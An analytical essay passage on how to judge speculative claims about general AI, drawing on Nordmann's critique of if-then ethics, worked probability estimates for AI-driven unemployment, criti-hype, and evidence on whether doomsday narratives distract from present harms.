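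Researchers willing to wait could test how accurately participants foresee harms. In 2023, Kieslich and colleagues collected stories about the news that take place in 2028, so someone could soon check which harms had occurred and which group had foreseen them. Future participants could make this easier by writing down how likely they think each harm is and what would count as it happening. The researchers would also need a list from experts for comparison, and a way to find harms that nobody had predicted.

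The chatbot stories suggest that the results might be mixed. Some described people who became lost in conversation with a chatbot and withdrew from everyone else. This is fairly close to the delusions among chatbot users that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, few people foresaw. Other participants expected chatbots to reduce the birth rate or make people abandon religion. A reader in 2024 could not have used the count of harms to tell which of these predictions to take seriously.

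Participants' knowledge of the present is much easier to check. In the workshops on manager clones, a young programmer explained that she used her weekly update and some casual chat with her boss to show what she had achieved, which she needed to do to get promoted. Her employer could test this claim about how her workplace runs now by looking at who got promoted last year.

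## Checking the step from "if" to "then"

Most of the harms on a workshop's list can be stated as an if-then sentence, such as "If the city lets an AI agent decide benefit claims, then the people it wrongs will stop appealing." Before a council spends money in response to such a warning, someone should check whether the "then" follows from the "if". Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused much of nanoethics of skipping this check.

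Nordmann was criticising nanoethics, the ethics of nanotechnology, where ethicists were debating implants that would expand the mind and treatments that would stop ageing. He didn't mind debates about Viagra or cosmetic surgery, since people can already use them. He objected when ethicists discussed something that was at best theoretically possible as though it were about to arrive.

### How the "if" disappears

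An if-and-then statement, in Nordmann's sense, opens with a technology that might be possible and ends with something we have to deal with now. For example, if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganize our economies. Or if machine intelligence leads to machines that act more and more on their own, we need to change our criminal codes to hold them responsible. The need arises only if the technology does, but because "we need to" is in the present tense, a reader who remembers only the second half will think the work should start today.

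Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepts the full conditional, that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality fairly soon is complicit in murder. This treats the open question as settled and shifts the accusation from people who withhold a cure to people who doubt a research programme.

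Nordmann quotes nobody who says this outright. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. Someone can agree with that without thinking that sceptics are murderers. So in 2007 Nordmann may have been shortening other people's arguments. But Marc Andreessen later made almost exactly this argument about AI in his manifesto, where he described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder.

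Extrapolating from a trend can also hide an "if". Nordmann found an example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they managed 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. According to the minutes, at "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

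The phrase "similar rate" could mean that the speed rises by the same amount every four years or by the same factor. If it rises by another 38 bits each time, patients would manage about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplies by 20, they would manage nearly 180,000. People speak at roughly 800 letters a minute, so neither calculation gives the forecast recorded in the minutes.

In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, at best about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. But the implants pick up the signals a patient sends when trying to speak. They don't read private thoughts, as the ethicists had worried they would.

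Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that if current climate trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded by asking two questions about the present, whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than by writing an ethics for life under water.

### Physical and technical possibility

Nordmann distinguishes physical possibility, which covers everything that doesn't contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers what people can build. Enthusiasts often point out that no law of nature rules their technology out, which Nordmann says establishes only physical possibility. For example, living for a thousand years would break no law of physics, but nobody knows how to make a person live that long.

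He supports the distinction with Alasdair Urquhart's complaint that arguments like Searle's Chinese room look powerful only until someone asks how much computing they require. If the room's rule book listed a reply to every possible message of 100 letters and spaces, it would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could print the book, even though it exists as a mathematical object.

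Language models hold typed conversations without looking up their replies in a list. So the distinction is a good reason to ask how someone would build a thing, but showing that one design is hopeless doesn't show that they all are. A critic also has to recheck the answer periodically, because several AI abilities that were only physically possible in 2007 are now sold commercially.

### Credulity

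Nordmann's first charge is that supposedly tough-minded foresight often rests on credulity. In 2006 a *Guardian* article predicted that in 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. It said this was "anything but" far-fetched, on the grounds that other people were predicting stranger things, and didn't draw on the opinion of any brain scientist or doctor.

Nordmann also criticizes Nick Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann interprets this to mean that we should take anything seriously unless we are sure it is impossible. He compares this reasoning to that of creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

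This is unfair to Bostrom, since "could well be false" claims more than "might conceivably be false". The example was also unlucky, because in late 2026 the claim that needs defending is that there will be no human-level AI in 2050. But Nordmann had a point about the reasoning. The passage he quotes gives no evidence for "could well", so readers in 2007 had no way to tell whether it was a good guess.

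The German philosopher Armin Grunwald answers this charge by giving speculation a different purpose. He allows it a place in thinking about future technology, provided the author makes clear what kind of knowledge each assumption rests on. Even with that condition met, he calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. By this he means the study of what a vision means, what it implies about human beings and how much anyone can know about it. In the benefits office, a philosopher working this way could ask why people want a human being to decide their claim. The answer might be valuable, but the council couldn't use it to work out how many officials to hire.

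Hansson makes a similar distinction in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*. Extreme examples are legitimate in basic moral philosophy if a principle is meant to hold even in extreme circumstances, though that assumption needs defending. They are harder to justify in applied ethics.

Both proposals rely on readers noticing which kind of work they are reading. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* asks authors to acknowledge that they are speculating and state the values they take for granted. That is good practice, but readers often remember the story and forget that it was speculative, much as some readers took the title of *AI 2027* for a firm date.

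### Wasted concern

The next charge is that ethical concern is scarce and speculation wastes it. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) based a two-page plea for less speculation on this charge. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later, the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought the ethics had now run ahead of the science, opening a new gap.

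Ethicists were discussing devices that read thoughts, for example, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation. This treatment already helped people with Parkinson's disease, and it can alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, since debating a promise makes it look more credible.

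They recommend that ethicists demand reality checks on promises and discuss particular nanotechnologies instead of "nanotechnology" in general. An antibacterial surface and a smaller computer chip raise different questions. The same advice applies to AI, because "AI" may mean a chatbot at the start of a sentence and a machine that runs the economy by the end.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that banning scenarios that seem too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, we should focus on whatever protects or creates the most value, and worrying about speculation distracts us from that. A very unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

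Roache is right that an unlikely danger can matter more than a certain nuisance, but her approach needs a rough probability, and for many scenarios nobody has one. David Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people argue only that a doubtful claim deserves at least a small probability, which is enough when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a disaster would cost €100 billion. The expected loss is €1 billion if its chance is 1%, but only €1 million if its chance is 0.001%. Those two probabilities justify very different budgets, yet few of us could tell them apart by intuition.

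Where Roache emphasizes what would be lost under a ban, Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) lists what speculation can add: overlooked values, new ways to frame an issue and new questions. She draws on the history of environmental ethics and cites Aldo Leopold, who in the 1940s described a moral community that included soils, waters, plants and animals. Leopold wasn't predicting anything, so a reality check would have had nothing to test. (*Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* recounts David Gunkel's similar defence of thinking about robot rights.) Michelfelder's argument is a good defence of speculating about values, but it gives less support to speculating about what engineers will build.

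Nordmann and Rip's own evidence is thin, because they name subjects that ethicists neglected but don't show that speculation caused the neglect. Swoboda and colleagues found the same weakness in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people. Lazar remarks in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that critics of looking ahead in AI ethics are now repeating what critics said about nanotechnology two decades ago.

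De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, offers a compromise in which what to study depends on how mature the technology is. Engineers rate maturity on a nine-level scale that NASA devised. At levels 1 to 3, when the technology is still basic research, de Jong would study the promises people make about it and who makes them. From level 4 it becomes reasonable to examine consequences as well, and by level 7 they should be the main subject. She makes an exception for possible catastrophes, such as a quantum computer that could break the encryption protecting today's communications.

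The scale suits drugs and sensors better than AI. Office agents are already at the top, while an agent that could run a whole benefits office may be somewhere in the middle. But AI companies can release a new ability in a software update, so an ethicist who waited for level 7 might have only a few weeks before millions of people were using the ability.

### Questions that make no sense

Nordmann's last objection is that some of the questions are unintelligible because, he thinks, we can't really imagine ourselves as something other than we are. For example, nobody is in a position to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of such people would start beating one another up. People therefore switch to an easier question, such as whether we could be stronger or sleep less, and end up discussing a human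 being as a list of features to upgrade.

This is a serious objection to theories of human enhancement, but it doesn't undermine most scenarios about general AI. An AI agent in a benefits office doesn't turn claimants into a different kind of being, and a claimant who is €90 a month short can say what is wrong with that.

Nordmann also leaves more room for imagination than his critics suggest. He recommends asking people whether they would choose roughly the body and mind they have if they could choose any. He says philosophers take such cases seriously enough to learn from them without believing them. He later told Roache that a thought experiment isn't speculative ethics, because it remains a "what if" throughout.

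Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, objects that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. People can think about the future to predict or plan strategy, but also to explore possibilities or to examine what a vision reveals about the people who hold it. Nordmann's arguments are mostly about claims to know what is coming. He approves of examining visions in this way but doesn't call it anticipation, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

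### Realistic possibilities

A warning needs a stricter standard than "not impossible", which almost anything meets, but a looser one than "likely", which would rule out warnings about most fires. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, proposes such a standard. He wants to study how people's values might change, and he needs a reason to leave out, for instance, a world whose only recognized good is the pleasure of scratching one's knee.

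Hopster calls a possibility realistic if it is compatible with what we know and also has some support, such as a mechanism that scientists understand or a precedent. What counts as realistic changes with the state of the world, so a remote possibility can become a near one.

A possibility can be realistic without being probable. The UN's climate panel rated an overturning of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely, but Hopster would probably still count it as a realistic possibility that would do enormous harm. For cases like this, he favours "storylines", consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. He also advises people who want to prevent harm to start with the worst changes and then ask which of them are realistic.

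De Jong's quantum computer passes Hopster's test. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a procedure that would break widely used encryption on a large enough quantum computer, so the mechanism is clear even though no such computer exists. Mass unemployment also passes, because more than a quarter of the workforce was out of work in Spain and Greece in 2013, and machines have often replaced workers.

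Hopster doesn't say how much support is enough, though, and a good storyteller can find a mechanism for nearly anything. (Lazar's technological horizon is similarly vague.) Nordmann's later work is stricter. He approves of firefighters rehearsing for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, because versions of such events have happened before, but he would not accept a mechanism that depends on several breakthroughs nobody has made. Hopster's standard is more useful for AI, where many important possibilities have no close precedent, but meeting it only shows that an if-then sentence deserves a closer look.

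### Writing the sentence out

The debate suggests a test that anyone can apply to a sentence about general AI.

1. Write out the conditional in full. Specify the capability, what would count as the consequence, where and by when. Put any demand for action in a sentence of its own.
2. List every step between the capability and the consequence, including everything that people would have to do.
3. Mark each step as evidence, assumption or choice. Evidence is something we can already observe. An assumption could turn out to be false, and a choice is up to somebody.
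4. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if the capability never arrived.

A typical sentence might read, "If we get general AI, there will be mass unemployment, so the government has to introduce a basic income." A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

The full conditional might be that if AI can do most desk work as well as people by 2035, then unemployment in a certain rich country will stay above 20% for three years before 2040. The demand is that the government have a basic income in place before then. The percentages in the table are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it have already happened.

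| Step | Kind | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most desk work as well as people by 2035 | Evidence for some work, such as programming. Assumption for the rest | 90% |
| It costs less than staff, even after someone has checked its work | Assumption, which employers could test | 80% |
| Most large employers use it, and the law lets them | Choice by employers and lawmakers | 80% |
| They cut jobs instead of producing more with the same staff | Choice by employers, partly under pressure from owners and unions | 70% |
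| People who lose their jobs can't find others quickly | Assumption | 60% |
| The government doesn't keep them in work through shorter hours, public jobs or wage subsidies | Choice by the government | 70% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all six happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17%.

Someone certain of the first step, that general AI is coming, would put the chance of mass unemployment by this route at 19%, only two percentage points higher than someone who gives general AI a 90% chance. Someone sure that it isn't coming would put the chance at zero. Nordmann's examples from 2007 were weakest at the first step, because nobody could build the technology. With AI, the capability is now often the best-supported step, and the doubtful steps come afterwards, when employers and governments have to act. Three of the six steps are choices, which the words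 "will be" in the original sentence obscured. Anyone who wants to prevent mass unemployment could start with those three.

The demand for a basic income needs its own argument, since other responses are possible. The demand also fails the last part of the test, because this reason for a basic income disappears if general AI never arrives. Supporters may have other reasons, such as reducing poverty.

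The argument would support a smaller proposal, such as the government preparing a scheme to pay part of people's wages in an emergency. Britain set one up in a hurry during the pandemic in 2020. Suppose it costs €10 million to keep the scheme ready, and doing so would save €10 billion if mass unemployment struck. Preparing it is then worthwhile if the chance of mass unemployment is above 0.1%. A basic income of €12,000 a year for 50 million adults would cost €600 billion a year, before any savings on other benefits. A 17% chance is more than enough to justify the wage scheme, but it is a weak argument for the basic income. Roache is therefore right that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation, though this doesn't justify every demand that comes after the "then", as Nordmann argues.

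### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% estimate, but the method was clearly flawed, because a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown strengths that will help with the rest. The later chances should have been higher.

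The steps to mass unemployment are linked in the same way. Take the four in the middle of the table, from the cost of AI to the shortage of other jobs, and suppose AI is equally likely to turn out excellent or mediocre. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is excellent and a 30% chance if it is mediocre. Somebody who doesn't know which to expect will give each step 60%, multiply, and get 0.6⁴, or 13%. But all four steps happen 66% of the time with excellent AI and about 1% of the time with mediocre AI, which averages 33%, more than twice the result of the simple multiplication.

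Links between steps can also make the outcome less likely. A government that ignores unemployment when it is low may act quickly when it starts to climb. If the 70% in the last row was based on ordinary years, the right figure for a crisis might be 40%, which would cut the overall chance from 17% to about 10%. Each percentage in the table therefore has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Even when people estimate the percentages this way, they tend to forget by the fifth row how strange the world would already be.

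A sceptic can also make any outcome look improbable by splitting it into more steps. "Employers use it" could become "employers hear of it", "they try it" and "they keep it". If the sceptic gives each of these an 80% chance, the chance that employers use it falls from 80% to 51%, although nothing about employers has changed. The chances of the smaller steps, multiplied together, must equal the chance of the step they replaced.

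The table also covers only one route to mass unemployment. Many narrower systems could each take over one occupation without anyone building a general AI. Or general AI could fail to arrive on time, and the resulting investment crash could cause a deep recession. Suppose these two routes have chances of 10% and 8%. If no two of the three routes can occur together, we add these chances to the original 17% and get 35%. If the routes are independent, the total is 31%. If the two smaller ones can occur only alongside the first, it stays at 17%. Here the routes mostly exclude one another, because the second and third both assume that general AI hasn't arrived, so the total is close to 35%. That is about twice the original figure, and about half of it comes from futures without general AI.

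## Checking for hype, distraction and dismissal

A writer can reason correctly from a scenario's premise and still misjudge present circumstances. The scenario may repeat a company's exaggerations while condemning the company. It may take up an evening that a council needed for a more serious problem. Or it may rule out a capability that soon goes on sale. Critics bring all three charges against stories about general AI, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

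### Critics who believe the brochure

Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. The word means criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them as warnings. Vinsel's examples include Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which portray social media companies as able to steer what people think and do. The companies tell advertisers much the same thing, so a critic who repeats it without checking how well the advertisements work helps promote their product.

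In 2024 Vinsel complained that scholars who say they care most about suffering keep choosing to study "barely existing" technologies. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Neil Selwyn, who studies education at Monash University, recognizes the habit in his own field. He was tempted to attack software that reads pupils' emotions and headbands that record their brain waves, although hardly any schools used either. Selwyn suspects that many firms care more about selling the idea to investors than the product to schools. If so, an alarmed article about the idea helps these firms promote it.

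Criti-hype can also lead readers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a company sells the benefits office software to detect lies in claimants' voices, and advertises it as 99% accurate. A critic accepts the figure and writes a story about a city where nobody can keep a secret from the state. In fact the software is right 80% of the time, and 2% of the 48,000 claimants lie. At 99% accuracy, it would catch 950 of the 960 liars and wrongly accuse 470 honest people. At 80%, it catches 768 and wrongly accuses 9,408. Readers of the story will ask for a privacy law, but the 9,408 people wrongly accused mostly need somebody to hear their appeals.

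Vinsel wants researchers to start from people's pain and then look for technology's part in it. Julia Ticona did this when she studied insecure workers, recruiting them in places like phone shops and petrol stations. They already had phones, and their trouble was that being connected tied them into a system that profited from their insecurity. A researcher who started from the newest app could easily have missed this. But this approach can find a harm only after someone suffers it, and by then, as Collingridge warned, the technology may be hard to change.

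### Saying "if" without endorsing the seller

A writer accused of criti-hype can fairly reply that "If the software hears every lie, claimants will lose their privacy" is not a claim that it hears any. Someone who thinks the company is a fraud can still believe the sentence, just as an atheist can say what would follow if God existed. The reply no longer works once the writer drops the "if" and treats the software's ability as a fact.

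A careful writer can also work out what happens if the product does what the seller claims and if it doesn't. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer do something like this in Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They point out that calling a product hype makes the technical claim that it can't do what the seller promises, and that many harms don't depend on whether it can. The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to search social media and cancel visas. If the software is accurate, it finds the students whose opinions the government dislikes, and if it isn't, it also catches other people, so everyone learns to keep quiet for fear of being next.

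Blix and Glimmer infer the government's aims from its conduct, and admit they don't know whether officials believed the sales pitch. Whether they did hardly matters to a frightened student, but it would matter to a lawyer, because an innocent mistake and a deliberate policy require different legal cases.

### An argument that ends other arguments

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, and AI has the best chance of solving it. For anyone who accepts this, no present harm counts against another data centre, because the promised benefit is unlimited and its promoters, unlike those of earlier technical fixes, don't have to explain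 how it will come about.

AI Now thinks the argument gives governments an excuse to leave today's systems alone and gets companies money for the next one. Nurses and teachers lose their say, because people treat them as the subjects of a great transformation rather than as experts in their own work. A critical scenario can easily sideline workers in the same way by accident. The benefits-office story would do this if it made the agent so capable that caseworkers had nothing to add. A caseworker who rings about a missing payslip may know something the designers don't.

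AI Now is less reliable on what AI can do than on Schmidt's argument. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Developers have since changed their training methods as well as the scale, so the respondents may be right about scaling and the survey still be a poor guide to what AI can do. AI Now also endorses the view that models can only rework what people have already created, which is hard to maintain now that models prove theorems nobody had proved before. Schmidt's argument still fails, because even if a machine designed a much better power station, people would have to agree on who pays for it and where it goes.

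### Is it "really" intelligent?

In *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, Hong (2024) objects to the question that dominates public talk about chatbots and image generators, whether the machine is "really" intelligent, creative or conscious. Hong thinks people who ask it keep mistaking output for process. When a poem reads as if somebody meant it, they suppose that something did. Hong doesn't consider this mistake stupid, and draws on the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who argued that people credit portraits, charms and carved canoes with powers of their own. Similarly, people in the 1960s credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding, and in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

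Hong calls the mistake strategic because some people profit from it. A public quarrel over whether a chatbot has feelings gives investors and ministers the impression that AI matters more than anything else. It also leaves out illustrators, whose going rate falls as clients learn to accept any picture that passes for an illustration, whether or not the machine is creative. Hong prefers to ask whether anyone should build the system, who would benefit and who would be harmed, which Jack Stilgoe calls a Weizenbaum test after ELIZA's inventor.

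This is right about the illustrators. But Hong also answers the question that people are supposed to drop, with a firm no. In Hong's account, the systems don't understand language, have no direct path to general intelligence, and will most likely end up as half-fake automation that is just convincing enough to sell. These are predictions, and the last has held up poorly in mathematics, where a proof has to be correct, unlike a picture, which may only have to look right.

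It would be better to ask whether a system is really intelligent separately from how often it is right, and at what. The benefits office can ignore the first question but not the second, because the system's mistakes affect how many people go without money they are owed.

Hong and AI Now both observe that enthusiasts and doomsayers share the premise that today's systems are leading to AGI. Many of them do, but their agreement is not evidence that the premise is false.

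### Do doomsday headlines crowd out present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that a possible catastrophe can deserve attention even if no one can confidently forecast it, and that people can deal with both present harms and future risks. The editorial assumes, as Nordmann did about nanotechnology, that people have a limited amount of concern. Researchers can test this assumption because it is a claim about people.

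*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

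Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the doomsday headlines changed these ratings compared with no headlines, in points on the scale.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
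| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction three or four could have appeared significant by chance.

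The doomsday headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but, on most measures, did not make them less worried about present harms. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

People in Study 2 who had read about doomsday thought that immediate harms would matter less (−0.42), as one would expect from the *Nature* editorial, and the result only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The effect didn't recur in Study 3. The p-value reported for that study implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. Study 3 was also bigger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. But it had no British participants, so it can't show whether the headlines affected the British half of Study 2 differently. "Do not distract"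 is therefore a little strong as a title. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says talk of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

Distraction is also hard to detect with a questionnaire. Someone who has spent a month reading about rogue machines may have stopped thinking about biased software, but a question about it will remind them. The experiments show that reading five headlines doesn't persuade people that present harms are unimportant, but they can't show what people would have thought about if nobody had asked.

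### Money, lobbying and lawmakers' time

The complaint concerns institutions as well as public worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Distraction is more plausible in a minister's schedule than in a survey, because a minister has limited hours to divide between issues.

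Lawmakers may also respond to different stories than the public does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction mobilized people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilized them most. Yet in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) says that lawmakers and journalists are far more convinced by people who warn of extinction than by sceptics.

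Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who attends AI policy meetings, reports that everyone there agrees when a participant says the law must stop AGI from controlling society, but that anyone who asks how AI companies might control society is considered "political". Salvaggio also says that nobody wants to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led to important changes in how companies built cars. This is one person's account of an unknown number of meetings, but it describes a way distraction can happen that a survey of the public would not reveal.

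The evidence on lobbying is incomplete. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had pressed the EU to soften its AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. That October *Politico* reported that a network backed by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The first report concerns rules for OpenAI's existing products, and neither report shows that talk of extinction pushed another subject off the agenda. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies use such talk as cover, since companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

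Some lawmakers have guarded against distraction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The EU's final AI Act covers both software that sorts job applicants and "systemic risks" from the largest models. These cases show that a legislature can address both immediate harms and possible catastrophes, but they don't show what either body would have done with the time it spent on catastrophe.

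There is even less evidence on research funding. A foundation that spends €2 million on work on extinction causes a distraction only if it takes the money from other work, such as a study of benefits software, rather than raising it separately. To check this, an outsider would need to know what the foundation had originally planned to fund, and foundations rarely publish that. Until someone finds out, a critic can reasonably say that a scenario might distract an institution, and should name the institution and what it might be distracted from.

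### Refusing to imagine it

The opposite mistake is to decide that a capability can't arrive, and so never think about what it would do. In 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused the political left of this in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe language models as devices that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. In autumn 2025 *n+1* also wrote that the technology's pace of improvement "will stall". Within weeks, companies released three models that, according to Kagan-Kans, made AI capable of changing daily life.

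Kagan-Kans traces the magazines' view to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender has argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't "in principle" learn its meaning. Kagan-Kans replies that this is a philosophical definition, which no improvement in the models could overturn, and that people who repeat it mistake it for a measurement. He also thinks this mistake does practical harm. For example, 44% of Republican political consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

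The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is angrier. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), he compares his own side's attitude to AI with the right's denial of climate change. Sceptics first said that chatbots only mimic, then that they would never reason, then that no serious business used them, then that AI was a bubble. Meanwhile, the length of the programming tasks AI could complete rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. Bregman grants that the web is full of machine-made rubbish, that the training data is biased and that AI uses an enormous amount of energy.

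His best example is a report that 95% of corporate AI pilots failed. He says the figure includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot. Out of 100 companies, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, so the success rate among those that tried was 25%. Many critics repeated the 95% figure without noticing this, because people check such numbers only when they dislike them.

Bregman makes a similar mistake himself when he writes that AI "capabilities" double every three months. His figures cover only the length of programming tasks, and the rise from 40 minutes to six hours in a year is a doubling about every four months. The comparison with climate denial is also unfair to the sceptics in one respect, because carbon dioxide has an agreed unit, while the people who measure AI still argue about what their scales mean. But the sceptics' record is poor, and so is almost everyone else's, since most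 of the forecasters Todd scored also expected too little progress.

Kagan-Kans chose his quotations, and he doesn't say how many articles in the same magazines took another view. One reader complained that he cites several sober criticisms from the left and then describes the left as refusing to listen. Another, a historian, wrote that scholars in the humanities mostly don't doubt that the models work, but worry that students get them before learning to do the task without them, and that a few companies have abolished the college essay. This objection gets stronger as the models improve. Selwyn, by contrast, thought that hardship, burnout and bad software caused far more of the troubles of students and teachers than companies like OpenAI did.

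### What a result can refute

In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, presented to humanities scholars on 10 February 2026, Bender (2026) lists six ways in which the making and selling of AI treats people as less than human. One is "ghost work", in which companies hide the people who label data and check outputs. Another is what she calls irrelationality, which includes systems that leave the people they mistreat with no standing to complain. She also criticizes a writer for likening language models to deafblind people, because she thinks comparing those people with something plainly not human demeans them. She urges scholars to refuse AI in their teaching and research.

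None of these objections depends on the models being bad. A company can underpay the people who label its data and still make an excellent product. But Bender mixes these objections with claims about the models' quality, as when she calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and asks anyone selling AI to show that it "isn't in fact slop".

Her best-known thought experiment also mixes an argument about what "meaning" requires with a prediction about systems that learn from text. In a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. Then one of them meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer. No result could refute the argument about meaning, but the prediction has failed, because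 a chatbot will now give sensible advice about bears. Many models also learn from images, so the premise that they have access only to the form of language is no longer true of them.

The table separates some of the claims in the dispute by what could count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| When a chatbot is right, it is right by chance (Bender in 2024, according to a critic) | Scores far above chance, which models now get routinely |
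| Improvements are often tricks of presentation (Salvaggio) | Gains where presentation earns nothing, as in mathematical proofs |
| A model trained only on text can't learn meaning (Bender and Koller) | No test score, if "meaning" requires contact with the world by definition |
| Companies hide the people whose work AI depends on (Bender) | Contracts, pay records and published credits |
| AI lowers wages even when its work is poor (Blix and Glimmer) | Pay that holds up for years in the trades most exposed to it |
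| Likening a model to a deafblind person is demeaning (Bender) | A better moral argument, perhaps from deafblind people |

The claims about labour are as open to evidence as the others, but the evidence comes from payrolls and interviews. Treating these claims as irrefutable is the same mistake as thinking a test score can settle them.

Francesco D'Isa, the critic in the first row, accuses *The AI Con*, Bender's 2025 book with Alex Hanna, of contradicting itself. In The Philosophical Salon, he praises its chapters on labour but says its argument about intelligence requires AI to be useless, while its argument about jobs requires AI to be good enough to replace translators. He writes that nobody would want the output if it were garbage.

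Blix and Glimmer answer that cheap furniture falls apart and still drives better furniture off the market. Suppose an illustrator's picture is worth €600 to a client and costs €400, leaving the client €200 ahead. A machine's picture is worth only €250 but costs €5, leaving the client €245 ahead. The illustrator now has to charge less than €355 to keep the job. AI can therefore do much worse work than a person and still cut that person's pay, so the book's account of lost jobs doesn't depend on the machine being good. It does depend on the machine being better than chance, and D'Isa is right on that point.

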